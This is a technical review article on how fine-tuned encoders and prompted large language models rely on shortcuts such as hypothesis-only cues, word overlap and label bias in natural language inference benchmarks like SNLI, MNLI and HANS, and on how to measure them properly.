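# Shortcut use by prompted large language models on natural language inference

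## Entailment tests, their shortcuts, and what prompting changes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers have used the task since the mid-2000s to test whether a program handles the meaning of sentences.

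In the late 2010s, the best systems were fine-tuned encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa. These networks first learn general patterns from a large body of text, and researchers then train them further on a labelled NLI dataset. They scored well, but studies from 2018 and 2019 traced a good part of the score to shortcuts, which are surface cues that happen to go with a label. Today people mostly prompt a large language model instead, with no training on the dataset. Prompted models may still use shortcuts, though there is a decent argument that removing the training should have removed them.

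### Where the sentence pairs come from

The two standard datasets have shortcuts largely because of how people wrote them. To build the Stanford corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed about 2,500 crowdworkers photo captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction.

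Entailment in this sense is looser than in logic. Workers could use what they knew about the world, and both sentences had to describe the same scene, since otherwise the pets on the couch could be different animals from the running dogs. People still mostly agree on the labels. Four other workers judged each pair in a sample of about a tenth of the 570,152 pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's intended label 91% of the time.

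MultiNLI, or MNLI, is the wider-ranging successor. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, fiction and the 9/11 Commission's report. They had 387 workers write three hypotheses for each premise in the same way, producing 433,000 pairs. So in both datasets, workers wrote each hypothesis, probably in a hurry, to fit a label they already had in mind.

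### Answering from the hypothesis alone

That way of writing leaves traces, which *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) calls annotation artifacts. Workers who need a false sentence tend to use "nobody", "no" or "never". For a true sentence, they often make the premise vaguer, so that a dog becomes an animal and a beach becomes "outdoors". For a neutral sentence, they often add a detail or a purpose that the premise doesn't mention. The dogs example in the SNLI instructions shows all of these strategies except negation, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers.

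To measure how well these traces predict the label, researchers train a classifier on hypotheses alone. They delete every premise from the labelled training set, fit a model to predict the label from the hypothesis, and test it on new hypotheses, also without their premises. If predicting the label required comparing the two sentences, such a model could do little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right 34.3% of the time on SNLI. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got 69.0% on the SNLI test set. On MNLI they got about 55%, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI with a simpler classifier that only counts words and word pairs.

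The information sits partly in single words. Poliak and colleagues computed, for each word *w* and label *l*, the share of the word's occurrences that carry the label:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three balanced labels, an uninformative word appears under each label about a third of the time. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, applied the same ratio to word pairs in SNLI and found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. But even the most informative words are fairly rare, so no single cue covers much of the data. The classifier reaches its 67 or 69% by combining many small patterns, including length, since neutral hypotheses tend to be long.

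Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, and their results support the idea that much of the problem comes from workers writing hypotheses to fit a given label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets where workers wrote the hypotheses. On four of the other eight, the classifier learned only to predict the most common label. Writing to a label doesn't explain every case, because the classifier also reached 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had generated automatically from older annotations, where always guessing the most common label would score 65.4%.

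A high score for a hypothesis-only classifier shows that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a model given both sentences uses it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three NLI systems of the time that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This suggests that the systems used the shortcut, but hard pairs may be hard for other reasons too. A more direct check is to keep the hypothesis and replace the premise with one that carries no information. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that under this check RoBERTa's accuracy was still 23.3 points higher on easy SNLI hypotheses than on hard ones, a gap that has to come from the hypothesis.

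### Answering from shared words

The other shortcut, the overlap heuristic, does use the premise, but only its words. Workers often write a true sentence by shortening the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A model trained on such data can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

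McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguished it from two narrower versions. The subsequence heuristic accepts any hypothesis that appears in the premise as an unbroken run of words. The constituent heuristic accepts only runs that are complete grammatical units of the premise, such as a whole clause. Every constituent is a subsequence and every subsequence is a case of overlap, so the three are nested. Each gives the right answer on some pairs and the wrong one on others:

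| Heuristic | A pair where it succeeds | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

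MNLI's training set contains little evidence against the lexical overlap heuristic, which predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only the premise's words. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 such pairs labeled entailment and 261 with other labels, so the heuristic is right on about 89% of them. Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), and a model can account for those by learning a separate rule about negation.

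An ordinary test set has the same imbalance, so it can't show whether a model relies on the heuristic or on what the sentences mean. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the heuristic is right half the time. For each of three heuristics, they wrote five templates where it gives the correct answer and five where it doesn't. One template of the second kind pairs "The lawyer by the actor ran" with "The actor ran" and has slots for the nouns, the preposition and the verb. This makes 30 subcases, each with 1,000 pairs.

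HANS also rules out some other explanations for failure. It uses plain vocabulary, mostly about doctors, judges and actors and what they do to one another, to keep the sentences plausible. It has no pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the hypothesis for being absurd. When a template depends on a verb taking a particular construction, the verb appears in that construction at least 50 times in MNLI. The pairs for a broader heuristic never fall under a narrower one.

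HANS also uses two labels, while MNLI uses three. Given the premise "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be labeled neutral, because the actor may have helped as well, or contradiction, because a reader would normally take the premise to imply that the actor did not. McCoy and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment, and they merged them in models' three-way answers too.

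They then tested four systems trained on MNLI. BERT was the strongest, with 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on which label was correct. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) repeated the fine-tuning 100 times, each time with different random starting weights for the final classifier and a different order of examples. The table gives the original HANS result and the averages from these repetitions, in per cent.

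| Pairs targeting | Entailed, original run | Not entailed, original run | Entailed, mean of 100 runs | Not entailed, mean of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 | 96 | 28 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 | 99 | 5 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 | 99 | 13 |

The six figures from the original run average about 55%, but accuracy is near-perfect on entailed pairs and near zero on the rest. This pattern results when a model labels practically every pair "entailment", and all the pairs in the set have hypotheses that reuse the premise's words. Random guessing would give about 50% in every column. A model that interpreted the sentences correctly but made occasional mistakes would make them on both labels, as crowdworkers did on HANS, where they got 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the rest right.

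A model could also produce the same split by answering "entailment" to every example on every test. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules this out, because MNLI has three roughly equal classes and a model that always gave one answer would score about 33%.

BERT was capable of learning the task, and the main problem seems to have been its training data more than the network. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training data, the retrained model scored 100% (to two digits) on new pairs in all six categories. Its results were less consistent when they left some templates out of the added data. In one such run, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, probably because the only passives in the added data were non-entailments and it had learned a new shortcut from them.

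The 100 runs all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%. A single score can therefore be misleading, because how strongly a model follows the heuristic can depend on the order of its training examples.

This work is old and concerns small models trained on one dataset, but the result still replicates. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again and got 52.4% on HANS, while RoBERTa, which has the same general design but more pretraining, got 74.5%. They also edited surface cues out of sentence pairs while preserving the correct label, and checked whether the model's prediction changed. Of ten cues that predict a label in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Models don't necessarily use even the strongly predictive cues in their training data. Pairing "always" or "every" in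 the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis affected neither model, although that cue has a very strong association in the data.

### Asking without training

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, argued for skipping task-specific training. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights and had been trained only to predict the next piece of text. They gave it tasks by writing them into its input. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, or demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, drawn at random from the task's training set. The weights stay fixed, so the model retains nothing from the demonstrations when the next prompt begins. Brown and colleagues called this approach in-context learning.

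For NLI a prompt might give the sentence about the two dogs, then "There are animals outdoors", and ask whether the second is true, false or undecided given the first. There are two ways to get an answer out. One uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The experimenter fixes a set of answer words, computes how probable each is as the next text, and takes the highest. Where answers differ in length, Brown and colleagues usually compared the probability per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), which for an answer *y* made of tokens y₁ … yₙ after a prompt *x* comes to ranking by

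(1/n) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The other way is to let the model write a reply and then look for the label in it. This works even when the provider doesn't release the model's probabilities, and it lets the model reason before it answers. But someone has to decide what to do with replies that contain no label or more than one.

The choice of label words matters in either case. "True" is a more common word than "undecided", so a model can favour it regardless of the premise and hypothesis.

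Brown and colleagues proposed prompting partly as a remedy for the problems above, citing both the HANS paper and the work on artifacts. They argued, roughly, that a model exploits accidental regularities more readily when it is more flexible and its training data is narrower. Fine-tuning trains a very flexible model on very narrow data, so it should be prone to this problem. A prompted model never trains on the narrow data, so it is never rewarded for learning that "nobody" goes with contradiction in SNLI, or that shared words go with entailment in MNLI.

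This argument seems right as far as it goes, but it covers only one mechanism, gradient updates on a skewed dataset. Brown and colleagues made an exception for regularities that occur very broadly in the pretraining text, and for few-shot prompts they claimed only a reduced risk. A model without the encoders' shortcuts can also still be bad at the task, and they reported that GPT-3 struggled with NLI even with demonstrations.

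### Four ways back in

Brown and colleagues named pretraining text as the exception. In ordinary writing, a sentence that repeats the words of an earlier one may well tend to agree with it, and a model could learn that tendency from predicting text, without training on an NLI dataset. The model may also have trained on the datasets themselves. SNLI and MNLI have been free to download for years, and when Brown and colleagues tried to filter benchmark test data out of GPT-3's training text, a bug left some of it in. Models also learn facts from pretraining, and a model may accept a hypothesis because it treats the hypothesis as a known fact, regardless of the premise (attestation bias).

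Later models may have picked up something similar. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and tested on hypotheses written by GPT-4. A BERT classifier got 72% on SNLI and 88% on GPT-4's sentences. So when GPT-4 writes a contradiction, it follows much the same patterns as a crowdworker, but more regularly. The result doesn't show whether GPT-4 also relies on those patterns when it judges entailment, or whether they come from pretraining or later training.

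Instruction tuning is one such later stage, and GPT-3 in 2020 had not gone through it. Developers now usually train a language model further on written instructions with good responses, often with human feedback, and this changes the weights. If the training mix includes labelled NLI pairs, the premise of the 2020 argument, that no weights train on the dataset, is false for that model. The model can again learn shortcuts from labelled examples, though the other tasks in the mix dilute the effect.

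Demonstrations in a prompt can introduce a shortcut without changing the model's weights. If every entailed example reuses its premise's words and no other example does, then "check for shared words" fits the examples as well as "check whether it follows". *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained specifically to learn from context pick up such features, though those networks are not general-purpose language models. Randomly drawn demonstrations are unlikely to teach the strict overlap heuristic. Based on counts in the HANS paper, pairs with complete overlap make up about 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so a prompt with ten random demonstrations would include at least one such pair only about 6% of the time. Partial overlap and telltale words are more common, and an experimenter who selects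 the demonstrations can include any pattern they choose.

Label bias is a tendency to give one answer whatever the input. It uses no cue, so it is not really a shortcut, but it can produce the same scores as one. A prompted model that leans heavily towards "true" will get nearly all the entailed HANS pairs right and nearly all the others wrong, as BERT did in 2019. BERT's MNLI score was high enough to rule out label bias as the explanation. A prompted model may have only a mediocre MNLI score or none, and its bias can change with the wording of the prompt, so this pattern of HANS scores is no longer enough to show that a model uses the heuristic.

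## Telling a shortcut from a leaning towards one answer

An experimenter can't separate label bias from the overlap heuristic using HANS alone, because all of its hypotheses reuse the premise's words. The experimenter also needs some pairs with low overlap, and has to score the two labels separately.

### What to measure

The basic quantities are:

- A_E, the share of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment".
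- A_N, the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels as not entailed.
- The mean of the two, (A_E + A_N) / 2, or balanced accuracy.
- F_high and F_low, the shares of non-entailed pairs that it wrongly labels "entailment" when overlap is high and when it is low.

Suppose a model ignores the sentences and answers "entailment" to a fixed fraction q of the pairs. Then A_E is q, A_N is 1 − q, and the mean is 50% whatever q is. So the mean shows whether the model can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and the gap between A_E and A_N shows which way it leans. Neither shows whether overlap causes the leaning, so the experimenter also has to compare F_high with F_low. Always answering "entailment" makes both 100%, while the overlap heuristic raises only F_high.

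Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, made this comparison for fine-tuned encoders. They defined overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, tested it on SNLI and sorted the SNLI pairs into seven bins by overlap. The table gives percentages for four of the bins.

| Overlap | Entailed pairs labelled "entailment" | Non-entailed pairs labelled "entailment" |
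|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 86.7 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 92.9 | 17.0 |
| 40% to just under 60% | 74.2 | 8.1 |
| None | 61.6 | 4.8 |

A model that always answered "entailment" would have 100 in every cell. BERT's wrong "entailment" answers fall from 86.7% to 4.8% as overlap decreases, so its answers depend on overlap or on something correlated with it. Most of the fall comes at the first step, when one or two words of the hypothesis are missing from the premise. A test set that counts 80% overlap as "high" would therefore mostly miss the effect.

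Non-entailed pairs with more overlap also tend to be harder, which complicates the comparison. One pair with no overlap has a woman tending a garden in the premise and a lady cooking dinner in the hypothesis, which is easy to reject. With complete overlap, the model may have to notice that a young lady is hugging the old man and not a young man. BERT may therefore be falling back on "entailment" whenever a pair is hard. The results on entailed pairs count against this explanation. Entailed pairs with no overlap can be hard too (a couple sits in the grass, so people are outside), but BERT wrongly rejects 38% of them. A fixed fallback answer can't produce both kinds of error. Rajaee and colleagues call the second kind the reverse bias, which makes low-overlap entailed pairs a useful part of the control.

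Some recent work still omits the control. *Don't Learn, Ground* includes an overlap test of 200 pairs, in which "The girl who greets the dog laughs" is paired once with "The girl laughs" and once with "The dog laughs". One of its methods, which matches the hypothesis against generated pictures of the premise, scored 56%, and the paper interprets this as a noticeable word overlap bias. But overlap is identical for both labels, and the paper reports only one accuracy for the whole set. Near-random guessing would also score about 56%. The score therefore doesn't establish an overlap bias, though there may be one, since the same method sometimes preferred hypotheses that named more of the objects in the picture.

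### Three models with similar and different scores

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested prompted models on HANS, split by label, and on 3,000 MNLI pairs, divided equally among the three labels. Few MNLI pairs have complete overlap, so MNLI can roughly substitute for the low-overlap control. For the rows below, each prompt contained three MNLI demonstrations. The HANS columns cover only the lexical overlap pairs, and all figures are percentages.

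| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | HANS, mean | MNLI, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 100.0 | 3.6 | 51.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 83.9 |

ChatGLM3-6B's HANS results look like those of a model that always uses the overlap heuristic, but answering "entailment" to nearly every pair, regardless of overlap, would also explain them, along with its MNLI score. A model that always answered "entailment" would score 33.3% on MNLI, and ChatGLM3-6B scored 35.6%. The extra 2.3 points mean that it correctly labelled at least 68 of the 2,000 non-entailed MNLI pairs, so its answer wasn't completely constant.

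This doesn't prove that the model ignored overlap, because a model that answered "entailment" at complete overlap and guessed at random everywhere else would also score 100%, 0% and about 33%. Counting how often the model answered "entailment" on MNLI would distinguish the two explanations. Yuan and colleagues did this for prompts without demonstrations and found that ChatGLM3-6B favoured "entailment" there. Label bias is therefore the more likely explanation, but either way the row is not evidence for the heuristic.

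LLaMA2-Chat-70B has almost the same HANS scores, but a constant answer can't explain its 57.8% on MNLI. Even if it labelled every entailed MNLI pair correctly, those pairs would contribute only 33.3 points. The other 24.5 must come from non-entailed pairs, which make up 66.7% of the set, so the model got at least 24.5 / 66.7 = 36.7% of them right. On the HANS overlap pairs, it got 3.6% right. The model therefore rejects hypotheses more often on some inputs than on others, and much less often on HANS.

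That fits the overlap heuristic, but HANS differs from MNLI in other ways. Its sentences come from templates, and rejecting the hypothesis usually requires attention to word order, whereas an MNLI contradiction may be obvious from its topic. The model might reject what is plainly false and answer "entailment" whenever it can't tell. The cause would then be a leaning towards "entailment" on hard pairs, and overlap would matter only because it makes pairs hard. Ruling this out would require low-overlap pairs of similar difficulty, such as HANS pairs with the repeated words replaced by synonyms. If the model, given "The doctors visited the lawyer", accepted "The attorney called on the physicians" as often as "The lawyer visited the doctors", shared words would not explain its answers.

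GPT-4 correctly labelled 99.3% of the non-entailed overlap pairs and 96.7% of the entailed ones, so neither a constant answer nor the lexical overlap heuristic explains its results. This covers only that one heuristic, though. On the subsequence pairs, with the same kind of prompt, GPT-4 correctly labelled 91.3% of the entailed pairs but only 71.3% of the non-entailed ones. HANS has been public since 2019, and GPT-4 may have seen it in training.

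### Merged labels, unusable replies and chance levels

Accuracy can mislead even when it is reported separately for each label. One reason is that the prompt often offers MNLI's three labels, and the experimenter then merges "neutral" and "contradiction" into "non-entailment" for HANS. A model choosing among the three at random would get 33% of the entailed pairs right and 67% of the others, so it would seem to resist the overlap heuristic even though it was guessing. A leaning towards "neutral" has the same effect. Without demonstrations, Mistral-7B got 53.9% of the entailed overlap pairs right and 96.2% of the non-entailed ones, and Yuan and colleagues found that it also answered "neutral" too often on MNLI. Its mean of 75% shows that it distinguished the two kinds of pair fairly well, but the leaning probably accounts for some of the 96.2%.

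How the experimenter merges the labels can matter too. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 40%, "neutral" 35% and "contradiction" 25%. If the experimenter takes the most probable label and then merges, the answer is "entailment". If the experimenter first adds up the other two, the answer is "non-entailment", with 60%. McCoy and colleagues tried both methods on their fine-tuned models and found little difference, because those models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. A prompted model may spread its probabilities more evenly, in which case the choice of method could change the result a lot.

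Replies that contain no usable label cause a different problem, because they lower both accuracies at once. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, used a prompt that had models describe the grammar of both sentences before answering. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled 8% of the entailed HANS pairs and 9% of the others correctly. Guessing or always giving the same answer would produce a mean of 50%. If every reply had been a valid label, a mean of 8.5% would require the model to distinguish the pairs very well and then reliably give the wrong label. It is much more likely that most replies didn't fit either label. The study had a similar problem on a task that involved turning statements into questions, where some models prompted without demonstrations just replied "True" or "No".

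It isn't safe to compute F_high as 1 − A_N. If A_N is 9%, the share of wrong "entailment" answers could be anywhere from 0% to 91%, depending on how many replies were unusable. If a program counts every reply without the word "entailment" as non-entailment, unusable replies also raise A_N and make the model look better at recognizing non-entailment than it is. Reporting unusable replies as a separate category avoids both problems.

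Chance levels cause trouble when someone reports a drop from MNLI to HANS. Guessing gets 33.3% on balanced three-way MNLI and 50% on HANS, so equal accuracies don't mean equal performance. A common adjustment rescales the score so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

adjusted accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy falls only 6 points, from 57.8% on MNLI to a mean of 51.8% on the overlap pairs. But its adjusted score falls from 36.7% to 3.6%, so it loses about nine tenths of its advantage over guessing. GPT-4's rises from 75.9% to 96.0%. For HANS, the adjusted score simplifies to A_E + A_N − 1. When all replies are valid, this is how much more often the model answers "entailment" to entailed pairs than to the others.

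The formula needs an accuracy with a fixed chance level, and A_N alone doesn't have one. A model that always rejects gets 100% on non-entailed pairs, and one that always accepts gets 0%. Yuan and colleagues describe Gemini-Pro's 47.2% on non-entailed constituent pairs as worse than random guessing at 50%, but 50% is the score for guessing between two equally likely answers, and guessing among three labels would score 67%. The mean avoids this problem, and for Gemini-Pro it is 62.6%, which is above chance.

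The adjustment also doesn't make the two tasks equally hard, since MNLI still requires models to distinguish neutral from contradiction, which HANS does not. It would be cleaner to merge those two labels in MNLI, as HANS does, and report A_E and A_N for both datasets.

### Missing knowledge or a poor prompt

If a model still accepts hypotheses more often when they share the premise's words, even with the controls in place, it may be unable to work out who did what to whom, or it may have that ability but not apply it to the question. BERT probably had the ability but didn't apply it. It got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Yet McCoy and colleagues point out that an earlier study had found the same version of BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some ability to tell subjects from objects.

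A prompted model may answer wrongly because it has trouble with the question itself. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests this on simpler tasks than NLI. One way to find out whether a model knows that "Every child has studied" is correct and "Every child have studied" is not is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences. Another is to ask the model in a prompt which sentence is better English. The second method requires the same grammatical knowledge, but the model must also understand the question and be able to report an answer.

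Hu and Levy tested both methods, comparing probabilities and prompting, on six models (three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5). They used 735 sentence pairs for grammar and further items for word prediction and plausibility. Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompts did better when they showed both sentences than when they asked about one at a time, at least for models that scored above chance. The answers from the two methods correlated less as the prompt moved away from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a related argument about smaller models.

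The linguist Roni Katzir disputed this distinction in 2023, arguing that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. People make slips that they can correct with more time, but a model computes its next-word probabilities in full every time, so extra time would not reveal any further competence. Hu and Levy suggest that sentence probabilities correspond to competence and answers to prompts to performance. They also note that demonstrations, or reasoning written out before the answer, can correct a model's errors, which is hard to explain if every error shows missing knowledge.

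A more technical objection is that probability isn't grammaticality. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) raises the concern that a model trained to predict text may favor the correct sentence just because it is the more likely string. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) partly concede this in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They treat a sentence's probability as depending on both how likely its message is and whether the writer expressed it correctly. A grammatical sentence with an unusual message can therefore be less probable than an ungrammatical one with a common message. For example, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. Comparing probabilities is informative about grammaticality only when the two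 sentences have nearly the same message, and Hu and colleagues defend the method for that case with tests on 280,000 such pairs in English and Chinese.

Newer results suggest that the gap between prompting and using probabilities is smaller and less regular than it was in 2023. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, ran both methods on 19 models with 1,444 Ukrainian sentence pairs. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the sentence order the second time. Ten models chose the same sentence both times on fewer than 5% of the pairs, which means they almost always named the same letter. Only four models passed the 60% consistency threshold for comparison. Three of these showed no significant difference between the methods, and the fourth did slightly better with probabilities.

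Babarytskyi and colleagues seem to go too far in treating prompted scores below that threshold as mostly a measure of answer position. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was consistent on only 19% of pairs but scored 84.6%. The scoring averages the model's preference over both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one letter, so the model is probably sensitive to the sentences despite its strong leaning. This averaging is in effect a simple form of calibration, and the result suggests that some apparent failures of knowledge are label bias.

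*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at scalar inferences (such as taking "some" to suggest "not all"), a task closer to NLI. Prompting and measuring probabilities often gave different results there too, but neither method was consistently more accurate.

It is also unclear what the direct measurement would be for entailment. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) had to rely on prompting to study ambiguous pronouns, because the next word is "he" whether it means John or Bill, and so its probability can't show how the model interprets it. NLI has a similar problem, since "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" are both good sentences. One could measure how probable the hypothesis is as a continuation of the premise, but people don't usually follow a sentence with everything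 it entails. Language models also tend to favour words that have just appeared, so this measure might well introduce the overlap effect it is meant to test for.

Experimenters can change the prompt and check whether the mean goes up. A higher A_N isn't enough. LLaMA2-Chat-70B got 40.7% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right without demonstrations, compared with 3.6% with three demonstrations. But its accuracy on entailed pairs was 66.9% instead of 100%, so the mean was only 53.8%, compared with 51.8% with demonstrations. Removing the demonstrations mostly made the model answer "entailment" less often. It hardly improved the model's ability to tell the pairs apart, so the higher A_N doesn't show that the demonstrations were hiding knowledge the model already had.

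GPT-4 is more likely to have knowledge that a prompt failed to draw out. Mueller and colleagues gave it eight MNLI demonstrations and asked whether the hypothesis was "definitely true". On the constituent pairs, it got 98% of the entailed ones and 49% of the others right. Yuan and colleagues used three demonstrations and the three MNLI labels, and it got 94% and 92% right. They may have used a different version of GPT-4, and Mueller and colleagues tested only 100 pairs per label, but sampling error can't explain a gap of 43 points on the non-entailed pairs. If the versions were similar, most of the errors under the first prompt came from how the model responded to that prompt, not from an inability to understand the sentences.

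## Does prompting avoid the overlap shortcut that fine-tuning produces?

Brown and colleagues argued that a prompted model should avoid the encoders' shortcuts because it never trains on the skewed data, but they didn't test GPT-3 on HANS. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* and concluded that few-shot prompting makes GPT-3 more robust than fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa. Their conclusion is partly right, because GPT-3 does resist the plain overlap heuristic. However, it scored no higher on HANS than RoBERTa, and other studies show that fine-tuning doesn't always produce the heuristic.

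### A smaller drop from a lower starting point

Si and colleagues tested code-davinci-002, a later relative of the 2020 GPT-3. They gave it 16 random demonstrations from MNLI and tested it on both MNLI and HANS. They also ran a parallel test on paraphrases, with demonstrations from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The challenge set was PAWS, whose pairs share nearly all their words, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" The encoders were trained on the full datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

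| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.2 | 89.1 | 77.6 |
| HANS | 71.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Drop from MNLI to HANS | 14.8 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| QQP | 91.3 | 89.0 | 83.5 |
| PAWS | 40.1 | 39.5 | 73.7 |
| Drop from QQP to PAWS | 51.2 | 49.5 | 9.8 |

GPT-3's score drops much less than RoBERTa's from MNLI to HANS, but RoBERTa scores higher on both. GPT-3's drop is smaller because it starts 11.5 points lower on MNLI, and it is still 1.8 points behind on HANS. A model that performs badly on both tests also has a small drop, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of robustness unless the models' MNLI scores are similar.

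The two tests also have different chance levels. Si and colleagues don't state how many labels they used for MNLI, but it was almost certainly three, since 89% is a normal three-label score for RoBERTa. After adjustment for chance, GPT-3 falls from 66% to 51% and RoBERTa from 84% to 54%. GPT-3 still loses less than RoBERTa, but its drop is about 15 points instead of the unadjusted 2.

The PAWS result looks stronger because GPT-3's score itself is far higher there. But PAWS is unbalanced. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) report in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that always answering "not a paraphrase", the more common label, scores 71.8% on the version made from Quora questions. If Si and colleagues used the same version, GPT-3 beat that baseline by only 2 points. Its QQP score shows that it doesn't always answer "not a paraphrase", but it may lean that way when two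 questions look alike. Accuracy for each label would settle this, but Si and colleagues give only overall accuracy.

The encoders' PAWS scores are well below the score for that constant answer, so they seem to treat shared words as a sign of paraphrase. However, prompting alone doesn't prevent this. With the same number of demonstrations, text-davinci-001, another GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights, scored 72.4% on QQP and 42.4% on PAWS, close to the encoders. With 4 demonstrations instead of 16, code-davinci-002 did worse on QQP (78.2%) and better on PAWS (80.5%).

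### Model size and amount of pretraining

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) also found clear differences between models in an earlier test, reported in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*. Microsoft and NVIDIA built Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3, and trained it only to predict text. Smith and colleagues turned each HANS pair into a true-or-false question and compared the model with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights.

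GPT-2 never did much better than guessing. It scored 54.8% without demonstrations, 49.9% with one and 49.8% with several. The larger model scored 51.6% without demonstrations, 60.0% with one and 70.2% with two.

The demonstrations probably helped in two ways. Two demonstrations raised the combined probability the model gave "True" and "False" from an average of 70% to 100%, and reduced its strong bias towards one of the two answers. Neither change would lift accuracy on a balanced test to 70% if the model couldn't tell the pairs apart, so it must already have had some ability to do so. GPT-2 apparently lacked that ability, or the demonstrations failed to bring it out.

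The evidence for the effect of pretraining is cleaner than the evidence for size. Smith and colleagues tested copies of the large model saved at different points in its training, and accuracy rose with the amount of text it had processed. Most copies did best with two demonstrations and got worse with more, but the final one, after 270 billion tokens, kept benefiting. They speculate that extra examples distract weaker models from the question. For size, they compared only two models, which also had different training data, so the difference between 50% and 70% isn't due to size alone.

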